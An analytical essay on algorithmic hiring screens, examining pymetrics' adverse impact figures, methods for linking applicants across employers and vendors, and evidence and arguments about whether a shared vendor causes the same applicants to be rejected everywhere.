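The company's best defense is the comparison with older tests. Its researchers note that Black candidates typically score about one standard deviation lower than white candidates on cognitive ability tests. If an employer sets a cutoff that half of white candidates pass, only 16% of Black candidates pass, for an impact ratio of 0.32. For work sample tests, in which candidates perform part of the job, the ratio is 0.60. An average of 0.84 or 0.93 is far better than either. Harver's *Gamified Hiring Assessments with pymetrics*, a product page by the vendor's current owner, calls the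 games "bias-reducing", which may well be true in comparison with a cognitive test.

But the average is a poor guide to the affected positions. With a gap of 29 points and a top selection rate of 70%, the ratio of selection rates would be about 0.59, no better than for a work sample test, which measures the job more directly. An employer hiring for one of these positions could not use the vendor's average to show that it had chosen a fairer method. Harver has not publicly explained the results for these positions and did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

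The 2026 study does not identify a less discriminatory alternative for these positions, but the vendor is much better placed to look for one. For the 82 positions with adverse impact against Black applicants, it could build alternative models from the same employees' results and use them to score the actual applicants. If an alternative identified the employer's successful staff about as well and had a ratio above 0.8, the employer would find it hard to argue that the disparity was unavoidable.

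## Following the same applicant across employers

An impact ratio compares groups of applicants for one position, so it doesn't show whether different employers' models reject the same people. To find out, a researcher has to identify the same applicant in several employers' records, and hardly anyone involved in hiring can do that.

### Who can see repeated rejection

The bank in the earlier example can't see whether the insurer turned down the same applicant. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, point out that firms can't fully observe their competitors' decisions, so a rule may look harmless to each firm and still do serious harm if they all use it. Their example is software that rejects people with gaps in employment. Someone who stopped work to look after a child could still be hired elsewhere if only one firm used it, but not if every firm did.

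Applicants rarely learn which software was involved in their rejections. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes the case of Kyle Behm, who was repeatedly rejected for jobs and eventually learned that all the firms he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm. The algorithm had seemingly marked him down for a mental health condition.

A vendor is better placed to follow an applicant across employers, because it has the same person's results for several clients. Pymetrics tells applicants that their profile "can be used to apply for any job within our ecosystem", meaning any job at one of its clients.

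Whether a vendor may compare those results depends on its terms and on data protection law. Pymetrics' *Terms of Service* (2019) let the company use applicants' data "for any purpose whatsoever", subject to the law and its privacy policy. Pymetrics' *Australian End User Agreement* (2022) let it use identifiable data only to provide its services, though it could use de-identified data for research and development. According to Harver's *Privacy Policy*, updated in March 2026, the hiring company is the "controller" of data from the pymetrics games and Harver is a "processor". Under European data protection law, a processor may use personal data only as the controller instructs. A vendor in this role would probably need its clients' permission to compare their rejections, and the clients have little reason to ask for the comparison.

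Other vendors keep their clients more separate. Workday, which sells recruiting software to thousands of employers, says in its *Recruitment Privacy Statement* that it does not control its customers' recruiting decisions, and it refers applicants back to the employers. An applicant who wants her full record would have to ask each employer separately.

### What counts as the same applicant

Two applications come from the same applicant if the same person submitted them, but a database can only approximate this with a rule, such as matching applications from the same account. Bommasani and colleagues don't explain how the vendor assigns the applicant IDs in the pymetrics records, but each ID presumably identifies an account. Four cases show where such a rule can be wrong, or where it correctly matches two applications that still don't give the applicant two separate chances.

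If an applicant signed up again with a different email address, the records would show two people with one application each instead of one person with two. The vendor's terms required a real name and email address, prohibited second accounts, and reserved the right to screen for abuse. The vendor warned that its detection methods were imperfect and could flag innocent users. Some people probably opened second accounts without being caught, so the number of applicants in the records is probably a little too high.

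**A retaken assessment.** If an applicant retakes the assessment, her ID still identifies her correctly, but the data behind it change. The vendor reuses gameplay for 330 days, and Bommasani and colleagues write that applicants can't retake the tests before then. (The 2019 and 2022 terms give 12 months, and the 2019 terms also let applicants keep their old results after that.) If she plays in March and applies to four more clients by December, all five models score the same half hour of play, so being ill or distracted that day could count against her with every client.

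Storing results like this is normal practice. The help page *After completing assessments, can I request my score?* explains that OPM, the US government's personnel agency, reuses an applicant's answers to most of its assessments for a year. The agency wants to protect the test questions and spare applicants repeated sessions, and it argues that the general competencies it measures change little within a year. OPM's *Assessment Methods* lists typical waiting periods before a retest as three months to three years for cognitive tests and up to three years for other assessments.

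Repeated rejection is harder to interpret when applications reuse stored gameplay, because five models may all reject someone based on the same unlucky session. The pymetrics records include dates and gameplay features, so researchers could compare people whose applications share one session with people who played again between applications. If results were much less consistent after a replay, much of the repeated rejection would come from reusing a single session. Bommasani and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

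When someone applies for two jobs at the same employer, that employer has both applications and could notice the pattern itself. Such applications help show whether the vendor's models agree, but are less useful for studying whether someone is shut out by many employers. Researchers should therefore count employers as well as positions.

Errors in the data can blur this distinction. Bommasani and colleagues found that the vendor had sometimes given different employers the same organization ID, which would have made applications to two companies look like applications to one. They corrected this and removed essentially identical applications, since an accidental resubmission could look like a second rejection. They don't give their exact rule for identifying duplicates, and one that is too broad would also delete real second attempts, but they report that their data cleaning as a whole had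 minimal effects.

When two employers share one model, an applicant whose gameplay is the same for both gets the same score. She might reasonably expect two evaluations, but she gets only one, and it can lead both companies to reject her. The matching scores are not evidence that different models agree, because the same model produced both.

### How many employers share a model

Bommasani and colleagues found that 42 of the 555 models in the records, about 8%, screened applicants at more than one employer. Of the 12,090 possible pairs among the 156 employers, 142 (1.2%) shared at least one model.

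At least one of these models must have served four or more employers. A model used by three employers creates three pairs, so 42 such models could create at most 126.

The researchers identified shared models by finding the same model ID at different employers. They warn that this may undercount shared models, because the vendor may have stored one model under several IDs. Such duplicates could be found using data from another part of the study, in which pymetrics ran 939 past applicants through 495 models. If two models with different IDs gave all 939 people exactly the same scores, they would almost certainly be the same model.

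Researchers need to follow applicants as well as models to learn how often people are rejected repeatedly. Even a perfect count would not show this, because very few applicants in the records applied to different employers that used the same model. Models from one vendor can also differ a lot, and models from different vendors can reject the same people, for example because they share training data.

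### Who applies more than once

Most of the people in the pymetrics records can't contribute to a study of repeated rejection, because they appear only once.

| Applications per person | Applicants | Share of applicants | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,837,952 | 84.16% | 67.6% |
| 2 | 368,192 | 10.92% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 101,518 | 3.01% | 7.3% |
| 4 | 35,712 | 1.06% | 3.4% |
| 5 to 9 | 27,351 | 0.81% | 3.8% |
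| 10 | 522 | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 11 or more | 885 | 0.03% | 0.3% |

The 534,180 people who applied more than once submitted about 1.36 million applications. (Bommasani and colleagues say 1.2 million in their text, but their detailed counts give the higher figure.) More than two-thirds of these people applied exactly twice. The published counts don't separate applications to different employers from applications to the same one, so the number of people who can be followed across employers is smaller than 534,180 by an unknown amount.

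People who apply often may also differ from everyone else, partly because people who find a job usually stop looking. Suppose 500 job seekers have a 40% chance of getting a job from each application, another 500 have a 5% chance, and everyone keeps applying until they succeed. After nine applications each, about five people from the first group and 315 from the second would still be looking. Nearly everyone who submitted a tenth application would come from the second group, so a high rejection rate among them would be weak evidence about job seekers in general.

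This effect is probably much weaker in the pymetrics records, which cover only part of anyone's job search, and other differences could have the opposite effect. For example, an ambitious graduate might apply to ten banks in a month without waiting for replies. The records can support conclusions about the people who applied to ten positions through this vendor, but not predictions about what would happen if everyone did.

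Frequent applicants may also choose similar jobs. Someone who applies for ten analyst positions faces ten models trained on the gameplay of analysts, who may play in similar ways. Ten rejections then show that she doesn't play like the analysts at these companies, but a model for sales jobs might still score her highly. Bommasani and colleagues address part of this problem with a simulation in which more models assess each applicant.

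The records also leave out applications through other vendors, so a person's job search may have gone much better or much worse than the records show. Researchers would need to link pymetrics's records to those of other vendors to find out, since more data from pymetrics alone would not help.

### How linking errors distort the results

Linking records between two databases can miss a match and count one person as two, or make a false match and count two people as one. Both errors usually make repeated rejection look rarer than it is.

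Suppose 1,000 people each apply through two vendors and 250 are rejected both times, a rate of 25%. If 100 of the 1,000 use a different email address the second time, the researcher can link only the other 900. If those 100 are a random sample, the number of linked applicants rejected twice falls to about 225, but the rate stays at 25%. But people who have just been rejected have more reason to open a new account. If 50 of the 100 were rejected twice, the measured rate falls to 200 out of 900, or about 22%.

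Now suppose that no links are missing but a tenth of them join two different people. Each vendor rejects 42% of applications, about the share pymetrics' models don't recommend. Two unrelated people would both be rejected about 0.42 × 0.42, or 18%, of the time. The measured rate is then 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 18%, or 24.3%. False links move the measured rate toward the rate expected by chance. The error can be worse for an individual, because two people with one rejection each may appear as one person rejected everywhere.

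### Shared identifiers and applicants' own lists

The simplest way to link records is to use an identifier that both databases already contain. Nordic countries give residents a personal number, which researchers there routinely use to link official registers. US employers usually ask for a Social Security number only after making an offer, so an email address is often the best identifier available for applicants.

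When applicants are matched by email address, the most common error is a missed link, because people change addresses or use more than one. Workday also lets applicants sign in with Apple's Hide My Email, which gives a website a substitute address. Missed links occur even within one company, and Workday's user guide has instructions for merging two candidate records with separate accounts. False links are rarer but can occur when family members share an address. The main privacy risk is that anyone who holds the combined file can see a person's whole job search, including applications she may want to hide from her current employer.

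Applicants can also link their own applications across employers. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California has developed a plan for this in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit over whether Workday's AI features discriminate against older applicants, among others. Derek Mobley says employers rejected him for more than 100 jobs he applied for through Workday's platform. Workday objected that it would be hard to identify everyone in a similar position. In May 2025, the court replied that the difficulties "do not appear insurmountable".

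In August the court set out a procedure in its *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (2025):

1. Each person fills in an online form and lists every employer to which they have applied through Workday since September 24, 2020.
2. An outside administrator compares these names with a confidential list of employers that had switched on the AI features.
3. The parties ask those employers what the software recommended for each person who joins the case.

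People have to type in the employers' names because Workday did not want to disclose its customer list. The court expected mistakes, so it told Workday to provide common misspellings and abbreviations too. People can still forget applications, especially after five years, and those who join a lawsuit are not a random sample of applicants. Employers also learn the names of applicants who join, and the plan required the notice to warn people of this.

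More than 15,000 people have joined the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a report on court filings from November 2026. Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. It also says that the applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. The court has not ruled on these arguments, but they show why only the algorithms' outputs, and not a list of employers, can establish how many of an applicant's rejections came from an algorithm.

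### Probabilistic record linkage

Without a shared identifier, researchers can compare several imperfect details, such as name, school and graduation year. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter set out the standard theory in 1969. For each detail $i$, the researcher estimates $m_i$, the probability that two records agree on it if they belong to the same person, and $u_i$, the probability that they agree on it if they belong to different people. Agreement multiplies the odds of a match by $m_i/u_i$, and disagreement multiplies them by $(1-m_i)/(1-u_i)$.

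Suppose two vendors have a million applicants each, and 100,000 people are in both databases. There are a trillion possible pairs, so the odds that a random pair is a match are about 1 in 10 million. The table shows how the odds change for two records with different email addresses but the same name, graduation year and school. The probabilities are invented but plausible.

| Detail | $m$ | $u$ | Odds multiplied by |
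|---|---|---|---|
| Same first name | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 |
| Same surname | 0.95 | 0.002 | 475 |
| Same graduation year | 0.90 | 0.05 | 18 |
| Different email address | 0.80 | almost 0 | 0.2 |
| Same school | 0.90 | 0.001 | 900 |

The first four details together multiply the odds by about 162,000, which sounds convincing, but the probability of a match is still only 1.6%. In databases this large, many people share a name and a graduation year. Adding the school raises the probability to about 94%. (The calculation treats the details as unrelated, which is not quite true.)

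The researcher must then choose a cutoff for what counts as a match. A stricter cutoff accepts fewer false matches but misses more true ones. Bommasani and colleagues made a similar choice when they decided which of Kline and colleagues' fictitious résumés to treat as one applicant.

Errors can also differ between groups. The US Census Bureau uses probabilistic linkage to give people in its surveys an anonymous key. In a 2014 study of the results, Bond, Brown and colleagues found that minorities, immigrants and people without a job were among those less likely to receive a key. Researchers studying repeated rejection would want to follow exactly these people. Probabilistic linkage also exposes more personal information than the other methods, because someone has to compare names and other details, usually in readable form.

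### Hashed identifiers and private matching

Vendors could hash email addresses to avoid exchanging them in readable form. A hash function turns an address into a random-looking string of characters, and the same address always gives the same string, so two vendors can compare strings instead of addresses. They need to standardize the addresses first, because a single different character gives a completely different string. Hashing is therefore very unlikely to link different addresses by mistake, but any typing error causes a missed link.

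Hashing alone protects privacy poorly, because anyone with a list of known addresses can hash them and look for matches. In 2014 New York City released data on about 173 million taxi trips with hashed license and medallion numbers. So few numbers were possible that a software developer hashed all of them and recovered the originals within hours. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents outsiders from doing this, but anyone who has the key still can.

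Private set intersection is a stronger method. Two parties use it to find out which entries their lists have in common without showing each other the rest. In one version, each vendor converts an address $x$ into a number $h(x)$ and raises it to a secret power, $a$ for one vendor and $b$ for the other. They exchange the results, and each applies its own power to the other's numbers. The order makes no difference:

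$$\big(h(x)^a\big)^b = \big(h(x)^b\big)^a.$$

An address on both lists therefore produces the same final number. The vendors do the arithmetic in a number system where working backwards to $h(x)$ is impractical, and neither vendor can test guesses without the other's secret power.

Researchers can study repeated rejection using only the number of shared applicants whom both vendors rejected, without learning who they are. Secure computation can produce just this total. One technique splits each value into random-looking parts and sends them to different servers. For example, it might store a 1 for "rejected" as 58 on one server and −57 on another. Neither number alone reveals the original value, but the servers can compute with the parts and reveal only the final sum.

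Organizations have used such methods on real data. Google has used a form of private matching to help advertisers measure how much people spent after seeing an advertisement, without either side seeing the other's individual records. In Boston, employers have pooled payroll figures to measure pay gaps without disclosing their own numbers. The closest precedent is a 2015 Estonian study that linked about ten million tax records to half a million education records, without the researchers seeing any individual records, to find out whether students who worked were less likely to graduate on time.

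These methods protect the data but don't correct errors in them. If an applicant used two email addresses, private matching will miss the link just as an ordinary comparison would, and nobody can look through the records to find the mistake. The results can also reveal some information about individuals. If only one person is on both lists, the total is that person's outcome. A vendor could add a particular person's address to its list to learn whether she applied through a competitor. The usual remedies are to suppress small totals and have an independent party check the lists.

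The main obstacle is probably persuading vendors to take part, not the cryptography. A vendor that joined would have to accept that the results might look bad, and its clients might also have to agree.

### Wage and unemployment records

Links to government records could show whether people the software rejected found work anyway. In the United States, most employers report each worker's earnings and Social Security number to the state every quarter for unemployment insurance. The Census Bureau already combines these reports in a program called Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics and replaces the Social Security numbers with anonymous keys. If a vendor gave the bureau its applicants' names and addresses, the bureau could try to assign each applicant the same key used in the earnings records. Researchers could then compare the later earnings of people with many rejections and people with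 few.

Using wage records would be much better than checking LinkedIn profiles, as Aka and colleagues did, because the records don't depend on what people choose to post. But they show jobs, not applications. Someone with no recorded wages may have been rejected everywhere, gone back to college, moved abroad or become self-employed. Unemployment claims would help distinguish some of these cases, but many unemployed people don't claim benefits. The records also wouldn't cover the many pymetrics applicants outside the United States.

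Missed links are especially harmful if researchers assume that everyone they can't find in the wage records is jobless, because they would then misclassify applicants who did find work. A false link gives the applicant a stranger's salary. The linked file would also be very sensitive, since it would contain people's earnings as well as their rejections. A government agency would therefore have to make the link and control access. Bommasani and colleagues could not have made it because they had only anonymous IDs and their contract prohibited re-identification.

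### Why EEO-1 reports cannot fill the gap

Each year, US companies with at least 100 employees file an EEO-1 report with the EEOC that counts their employees by job category, sex, and race or ethnicity. Bommasani and colleagues explain that nobody can use these reports to link outcomes across employers, because the data are aggregated and anonymous.

The reports cover employees rather than applicants, so removing the anonymity would not be enough to follow an applicant across employers. If ten companies reject the same person, she appears in none of their reports. The reports would look the same if the companies had rejected ten different people, or if those people had never applied. They also don't record which companies use screening software. Even perfect counts by race and sex could miss a group of people who are repeatedly rejected, because they might not share a race or sex.

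Where applicants can't be linked across employers for privacy reasons, Bommasani and colleagues suggest tracking the unemployment rate and the length of job searches in the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of US households. These figures could show that more people are searching for a long time, but not that algorithms are the reason, since a recession would have the same effect.

Jain and colleagues want the EEOC to collect information on which candidates employers reject, and to check how much the rejections overlap and whether algorithms drive them. They argue that regulators are best placed to do this because they can require firms to report while protecting privacy and trade secrets. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies could instead use their investigative powers to get records from vendors. That seems a more practical start, because a vendor like pymetrics already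 has one ID for each applicant across all its clients. A regulator that collected rejections from individual employers would have to match the applicants itself, which would introduce errors.

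## Measuring whether applicants are rejected everywhere

An applicant is systemically rejected if she gets no positive recommendation for any position she applied to. In the pymetrics records, this means every model that assessed her gave her a score below 0.5. These applicants are easy to count because each has one ID. Estimating how many there would be without a shared vendor is much harder.

### Where the hypothesis comes from

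The formal study of algorithmic monoculture began by examining harm to employers. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. They prove that both firms may rationally choose the algorithm even though they would hire better people on average if both used their own judgment.

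Suppose two firms in turn each hire one of three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. Each firm's own ranking is correct 60% of the time and the algorithm's is correct 63% of the time; otherwise, the order is random. Whatever the other firm does, each firm does slightly better with the algorithm. But if both use it, their two hires are worth 13.15 in total on average, compared with 13.2 if both use their own rankings. This is because when the algorithm makes a mistake, the second firm uses the same faulty ranking, whereas its own ranking would give it another chance to identify the best remaining candidate.

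Kleinberg and Raghavan mention applicants who are "locked out of the market" as a common concern, but their result is about the quality of hires. In 2022, Kathleen Creel, who later co-wrote the pymetrics study, and Deborah Hellman focused on the applicants. According to Jain and colleagues, the two argued that excluding the same people throughout a sector is unfair to them even if the algorithm is accurate overall.

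*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to measure whether the same people are rejected everywhere. It also proposed that decision-makers who share components, such as training data, will fail the same people more often. In the paper's experiments, sharing training data reliably had this effect. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects, depending on how the researchers adapted it to each task. Knowing that two models were built on the same pretrained model is therefore not enough to predict how similar their decisions will be.

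### The independence baseline

The observed rate of systemic rejection is the share of applicants who are not recommended for any position they applied to, calculated separately for people with two applications, three applications and so on. The rate alone is weak evidence of monoculture, because it also depends on how selective the positions are. If every position rejects 80% of its applicants, many people will be rejected everywhere even if the employers' decisions are unrelated.

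Researchers therefore compare the observed rate with an independence baseline, the rate expected if the decisions were independent. Suppose an applicant applies to three positions with recommendation rates of 70%, 60% and 50%. If the decisions are independent, her chance of getting no recommendation is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%. The same reasoning gives a 29% chance of one recommendation, 44% of two and 21% of three. These probabilities form a Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent trials with different chances of success.

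Real applicants apply to different positions, so Bommasani and colleagues do this calculation for each person and take the average. If $J_i$ is the set of positions that applicant $i$ applied to, and $s_j$ is the selection rate of position $j$, the baseline for $N$ applicants is

$$P_{\text{baseline}}(0) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\prod_{j \in J_i}(1 - s_j).$$

The baseline is how often all the applicants would fail if a different, randomly chosen applicant were sent to each position. If 12% of real applicants failed at all three positions in the example, systemic rejection would be twice the baseline rate.

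*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used this baseline to compare commercial AI systems. On one set of 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, three speech recognizers failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on the same recording 2.7% of the time, but they did so 12.9% of the time. Shared failures exceeded the baseline on all 11 datasets the researchers examined.

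A rejected applicant may have been unsuited to the job, so a rejection is not necessarily an error. *Picking on the Same Person* gives the example of people who apply to work as lawyers without having passed the bar exam. In speech recognition, by contrast, a recording of the word "seven" has a correct answer, so a failure to recognize it is an error.

### Rejection rates in the pymetrics records

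Of the applicants with four applications, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those with ten. The 4% figure appears in the study's abstract, but it represents only about 21 of 522 people, and its margin of error runs from roughly 2.6% to 6.1%. The 10% figure represents about 3,600 people and is a much firmer basis for conclusions.

Bommasani and colleagues found that the observed rate exceeded the baseline for every number of applications. They plot the baseline rates without listing them, but we can estimate them roughly. If every position rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average in the records, independent decisions would leave 3.1% of people with no recommendation after four applications and 0.02% after ten. Elsewhere the researchers put the pass rate at about 50%, which would give 6.3% and 0.1%. So the observed rate is perhaps two or three times the baseline at four applications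 and at least 40 times at ten.

Applying more often helped less than it would have if the decisions had been independent. Between four and ten applications, the observed rate of being rejected everywhere fell by only about 14% with each extra application, rather than by 50% or more.

A chi-squared test, which measures how far a set of counts departs from what a theory predicts, gave a value of 18,481. This rules out chance as an explanation but does not measure the size of the effect. With 534,180 people, even an observed rate of 11% against a baseline of 10% would give a value of about 590, well above the 3.84 needed for significance.

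At the opposite extreme, if all the models made the same decision about each person, about 42% of applicants would be rejected everywhere, whether they applied to four positions or ten. The observed rates of 10% and 4% are much closer to those expected from independent decisions than to this complete monoculture.

### What the gap can come from

The baseline assumes that all applicants to a position are equally likely to get a recommendation. No sensible selection procedure has this property, because employers want to tell applicants apart. Exceeding the baseline therefore doesn't show that a shared vendor is responsible.

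Suppose four employers decide independently. Each rejects half of the applicants 20% of the time and the other half 60% of the time, perhaps because the second half have less relevant experience. The overall rejection rate is 40%, so the baseline for four applications is $0.4^4$, or 2.6%. The true rate of systemic rejection is the average of $0.2^4$ and $0.6^4$, or 6.6%. This is two and a half times the baseline, even though there is no monoculture.

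A slightly different mix can reproduce the published rates almost exactly, with 12% of applicants facing a 90% chance of rejection at each position and everyone else facing a 40% chance.

| Scenario | No recommendation after four applications | No recommendation after ten applications |
|---|---|---|
| pymetrics records | 10% | 4% |
| Independent decisions, everyone has a 42% chance of rejection | 3.1% | 0.02% |
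| Independent decisions, everyone has a 50% chance of rejection | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Independent decisions, 12% of applicants have a 90% chance of rejection and the rest 40% | 10.1% | 4.2% |
| One decision shared by all positions, 42% chance of rejection | 42% | 42% |

The vendor may still be responsible, because its games could be why some people face a 90% chance of rejection. Some of these people may be poor candidates for every job they applied for, and other vendors would probably reject them too. Others may have had one bad session that pymetrics reused, or may play in a way that the models score low even though they would do the job well. An unrelated vendor would be less likely to repeat those errors. The rates alone can't show how many people are in each group.

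Toups and colleagues considered the same issue but kept independence as their main baseline, because whether a case is "hard" depends on who is judging it and they did not want to build one judge's view into the measure. This is a good reason to use the baseline to describe how concentrated failures are, but not to attribute them to a shared supplier. A model with easy and hard cases fit their data much better, but only if about a quarter of the cases were some 3.5 times as hard as average, values they called "quite extreme". The contrast in the mix above is smaller, with 12% of applicants facing about twice the average chance of rejection.

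People working separately also tend to get the same cases wrong. Toups and colleagues compared two skin-cancer models with two board-certified dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' outcomes were even more uniform than the models'. In hiring, managers at different companies may want the same skills or share the same prejudices. A labor market without algorithms would therefore probably exceed the independence baseline too, which makes that market the more relevant comparison.

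Some of the gap could also come from counting positions rather than models, since positions that share a model don't give an applicant separate evaluations. If everyone with four applications had been evaluated by only three different models, independent decisions would leave 7% to 13% of them with no recommendation, which could account for the observed 10%. But most repeat applications probably went to a new model. In a random sample that Bommasani and colleagues drew for a simulation, an average of 1.23 models evaluated each applicant, almost the same as the average of 1.24 applications per person in the full records.

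### The comparison with fictitious applicants

Bommasani and colleagues recognize that using independence as a benchmark needs some support, and they looked for that support in the correspondence study of 108 large companies by Kline and colleagues. If screening by many separate employers matches the independence baseline in that study but screening by one vendor does not, the vendor looks like the cause.

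The difficulty is that Kline and colleagues hardly ever sent the same résumé twice. To create applicants with several applications, the later researchers treated two résumés as the same person if they matched on 11 variables:

- first name, last name, race and gender;
- whether the applicant was over 40 and had an associate degree;
- membership of an LGBTQ, political or academic club;
- whether the résumé listed gender-neutral pronouns or pronouns matching the applicant's gender.

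Home addresses could differ because Kline and colleagues had chosen each one to be near the job. This produced about 16,700 "applicants", roughly half of whom had only one application.

The baseline fits these data well. Among applicants with two applications, 58.2% got no reply from either employer, against a predicted 57.7%. Among those with ten, 3.2% got no replies, against a predicted 6.4%, a difference of only about four people. Overall, the chi-squared value was 20.05 and the p-value 0.69. If the employers' decisions were independent, deviations at least this large would occur 69% of the time, so the test gives no reason to doubt independence.

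The sample is large enough to detect sizeable differences between applicants. If half of the fictitious applicants had faced a 66% chance of rejection on each application and half an 86% chance, about 184 of those with 10 to 20 applications would have been rejected everywhere, compared with 64 under the baseline. The published rates imply that 66 were, so the fictitious applicants can't have differed much in their appeal to employers.

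But Kline and colleagues deliberately made the résumés equally appealing. In the example with four unrelated employers, differences in appeal pushed systemic rejection above the baseline. The experiment therefore removed the main reason rejections would not be independent in a market without a shared vendor, so its result can't show how often separate employers would reject the same real people.

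Even the racial gap in replies that Kline and colleagues found, about two percentage points, would have little effect on the result of this test. With equal numbers of applicants in each group and four applications per applicant, it would raise the rate of systemic rejection by about 0.04 percentage points.

The two datasets differ in other ways, several of which Bommasani and colleagues list. The pymetrics applicants applied worldwide for jobs up to director level, while the experiment covered only entry-level jobs in the United States. Some companies in the experiment probably used algorithms too, but from various vendors. The difference in selection rates matters less, because the baseline adjusts for it.

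The researchers write that the excess "may be a distinctive feature" of assessment by a single provider. Creel went further in an interview with Smith. She described the worry that a shared vendor could keep some applicants from getting any interviews, and said the study was the first to show this effect in real hiring data. The records show a narrower result, that one vendor repeatedly gave some applicants negative recommendations.

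A more convincing comparison would have several unrelated vendors assess the same real people for similar jobs. If two pymetrics models agreed about applicants much more often than a pymetrics model and a competitor's model did, the extra agreement would be hard to explain by the applicants' quality. If both pairs agreed equally often, sharing a vendor would not be the cause of the agreement. The researchers would still need a measure of job performance to know whether the shared results were mistakes.

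### Simulating applications to every model

People with no recommendations may simply have applied for the wrong jobs. Normally nobody could check this, because an employer evaluates only the people who apply. But an algorithm can score anyone whose data it has, and it gives the same answer each time. Bommasani and colleagues used this to find out what would have happened if applicants had applied more widely:

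1. They drew 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score each of them with 495 models. Changes in the company's systems over the years meant that only 939 people could be scored.
2. They counted how many models recommended each person. No one failed with every model, and the person with the fewest recommendations still had 52, or 11% of the models.
3. They narrowed the models to ones an applicant might plausibly have met. This "connected set" contains every model that shares at least one applicant with a model the person had really met.
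4. They drew a given number of models at random from each person's connected set, calculated how many people got no recommendation, and repeated this for different numbers of models.

For example, suppose an applicant applied only to a bank. If someone else applied to both the bank and an insurer, the first applicant's connected set also includes the insurer's model. A third person who applied to the insurer and a retailer, but not the bank, would not add the retailer's model to that set. Using connected sets raised the average number of models per applicant from 1.23 to 145.

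With models drawn from the connected sets, systemic rejection first fell below 0.1% at 25 models, compared with 10 under the independence baseline. The researchers conclude that applicants would need to apply to at least 25 positions to be almost certain of one recommendation, or more if some positions share a model.

The simulation improves on the observed rates by using a random sample of applicants, instead of the few who applied many times, and by sending each simulated application to a different model. The excess over the baseline remains, so neither unusual applicants nor shared models can fully explain it. But the simulation uses the same baseline, and some applicants would still do worse than others for good reasons. It also relies on one set of gameplay per person.

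The figure of 25 is an average over applicants. Most people would need far fewer applications, but some would need more. If the person with 52 recommendations applied to 25 of the 495 models at random, she would still have about a 6% chance of getting no recommendations. She would need nearly 60 applications to bring that chance below 0.1%.

Nobody in the sample was rejected by every model, which is reassuring because it means the vendor's games don't exclude a large group of people everywhere. Bommasani and colleagues overstate this slightly when they write that every applicant would be recommended by at least one model. A sample of 939 with no such cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or some 10,700 of the 3.4 million applicants. A recommendation is also useful only if the person can do the job and wants it. Someone looking for work as a financial analyst gains little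 from a recommendation for a warehouse job in another country.

The connected set only partly deals with this. A single shared applicant is enough to connect two models, so one person who applied to both a bank and a warehouse makes the warehouse's model available to everyone who applied to the bank. Requiring, say, 20 shared applicants would give a smaller and more realistic set. If the models in that set also agreed more with one another, applicants would need more than 25 applications.

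### Whether a shared algorithm leaves more people jobless

The philosopher Brian Hedden and the computer scientist Manish Raghavan, a co-author of the 2021 model, criticize the monoculture hypothesis in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*. They accept that a shared algorithm can reject the same people repeatedly, but deny that it leaves more people without work. They draw on *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023), which models a market with many firms and a fixed number of jobs.

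Suppose 100 people apply to two firms with 20 openings each. If both firms use the same ranking, they can fill their jobs by making offers to the same top 40 people, each of whom then picks a firm. If the rankings are independent, each firm needs to make offers to only about its top 23. About five people get two offers, and 40 get at least one. The shared ranking makes rejections overlap more, but each firm also has to go further down the list, so 60 people are left without work in both cases.

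The argument is correct given its assumptions, and it shows that repeated rejection can rise without a rise in unemployment. Hedden and Raghavan note that the conclusion changes if firms hire everyone above a fixed score, because independent algorithms would then lead to more hiring. They think it unrealistic that the choice of algorithm would create jobs in this way.

In the published analyses, pymetrics recommends everyone who scores above 0.5, however many openings there are, so more agreement between models means more people with no recommendation. The number of interviews and jobs stays the same. The 2026 results are therefore compatible with the critics' argument, because the results concern screening and the argument concerns hiring.

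Hedden and Raghavan reply that passing a screen is of little value to someone who doesn't get the job, apart from some encouragement or interview practice. They also argue that applicants who fail a screen still had a chance, just as a team that misses the playoffs had one at the start of the season. Jain and colleagues would answer that the structure of opportunities matters in itself. They borrow the idea of a severe bottleneck from the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, meaning a decision point that affects many opportunities and strictly controls access to them. On this view, society should widen a severe bottleneck even if the test is accurate, because people with other talents need other routes to success. The ideal is reasonable, but the pymetrics evidence gives it limited support, since the vendor covers only part of the labor market and even the least successful person in the simulation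 got 52 recommendations.

A stronger reply is that a shared algorithm changes who is left without a job. In Peng and Garg's model, firms that judge candidates independently hire almost only the best ones, provided there are enough firms and very large errors are rare. A good candidate whom one firm underrates will probably impress another. If the firms share an algorithm, a single error can exclude her from all of them, and someone less able takes the job. The number of unemployed people stays the same, but more of them are good candidates who were rejected by mistake. Peng and Garg add that their results do not address the concern that a shared algorithm could spread racial or other biases.

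Applicants can also gain from a shared algorithm in this model. Anyone who gets an offer gets one from every firm she applied to, so she can take her first choice. People who can send many applications have no advantage, because every firm makes the same decision about them. Pymetrics' clients are far from making identical decisions, given how much extra applications helped in the simulation.

Hedden and Raghavan question whether independent errors are realistic. Recruiters share prejudices, and separate algorithms often learn from overlapping data, so a market with many algorithms may repeat mistakes too. They also point out that a single algorithm could average the scores of many others. In their simulations, this combined algorithm picked slightly better candidates than separate algorithms did, and both did better than an ordinary shared one. But they doubt it would be practical to build,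 since someone would have to collect all the data the separate algorithms use.

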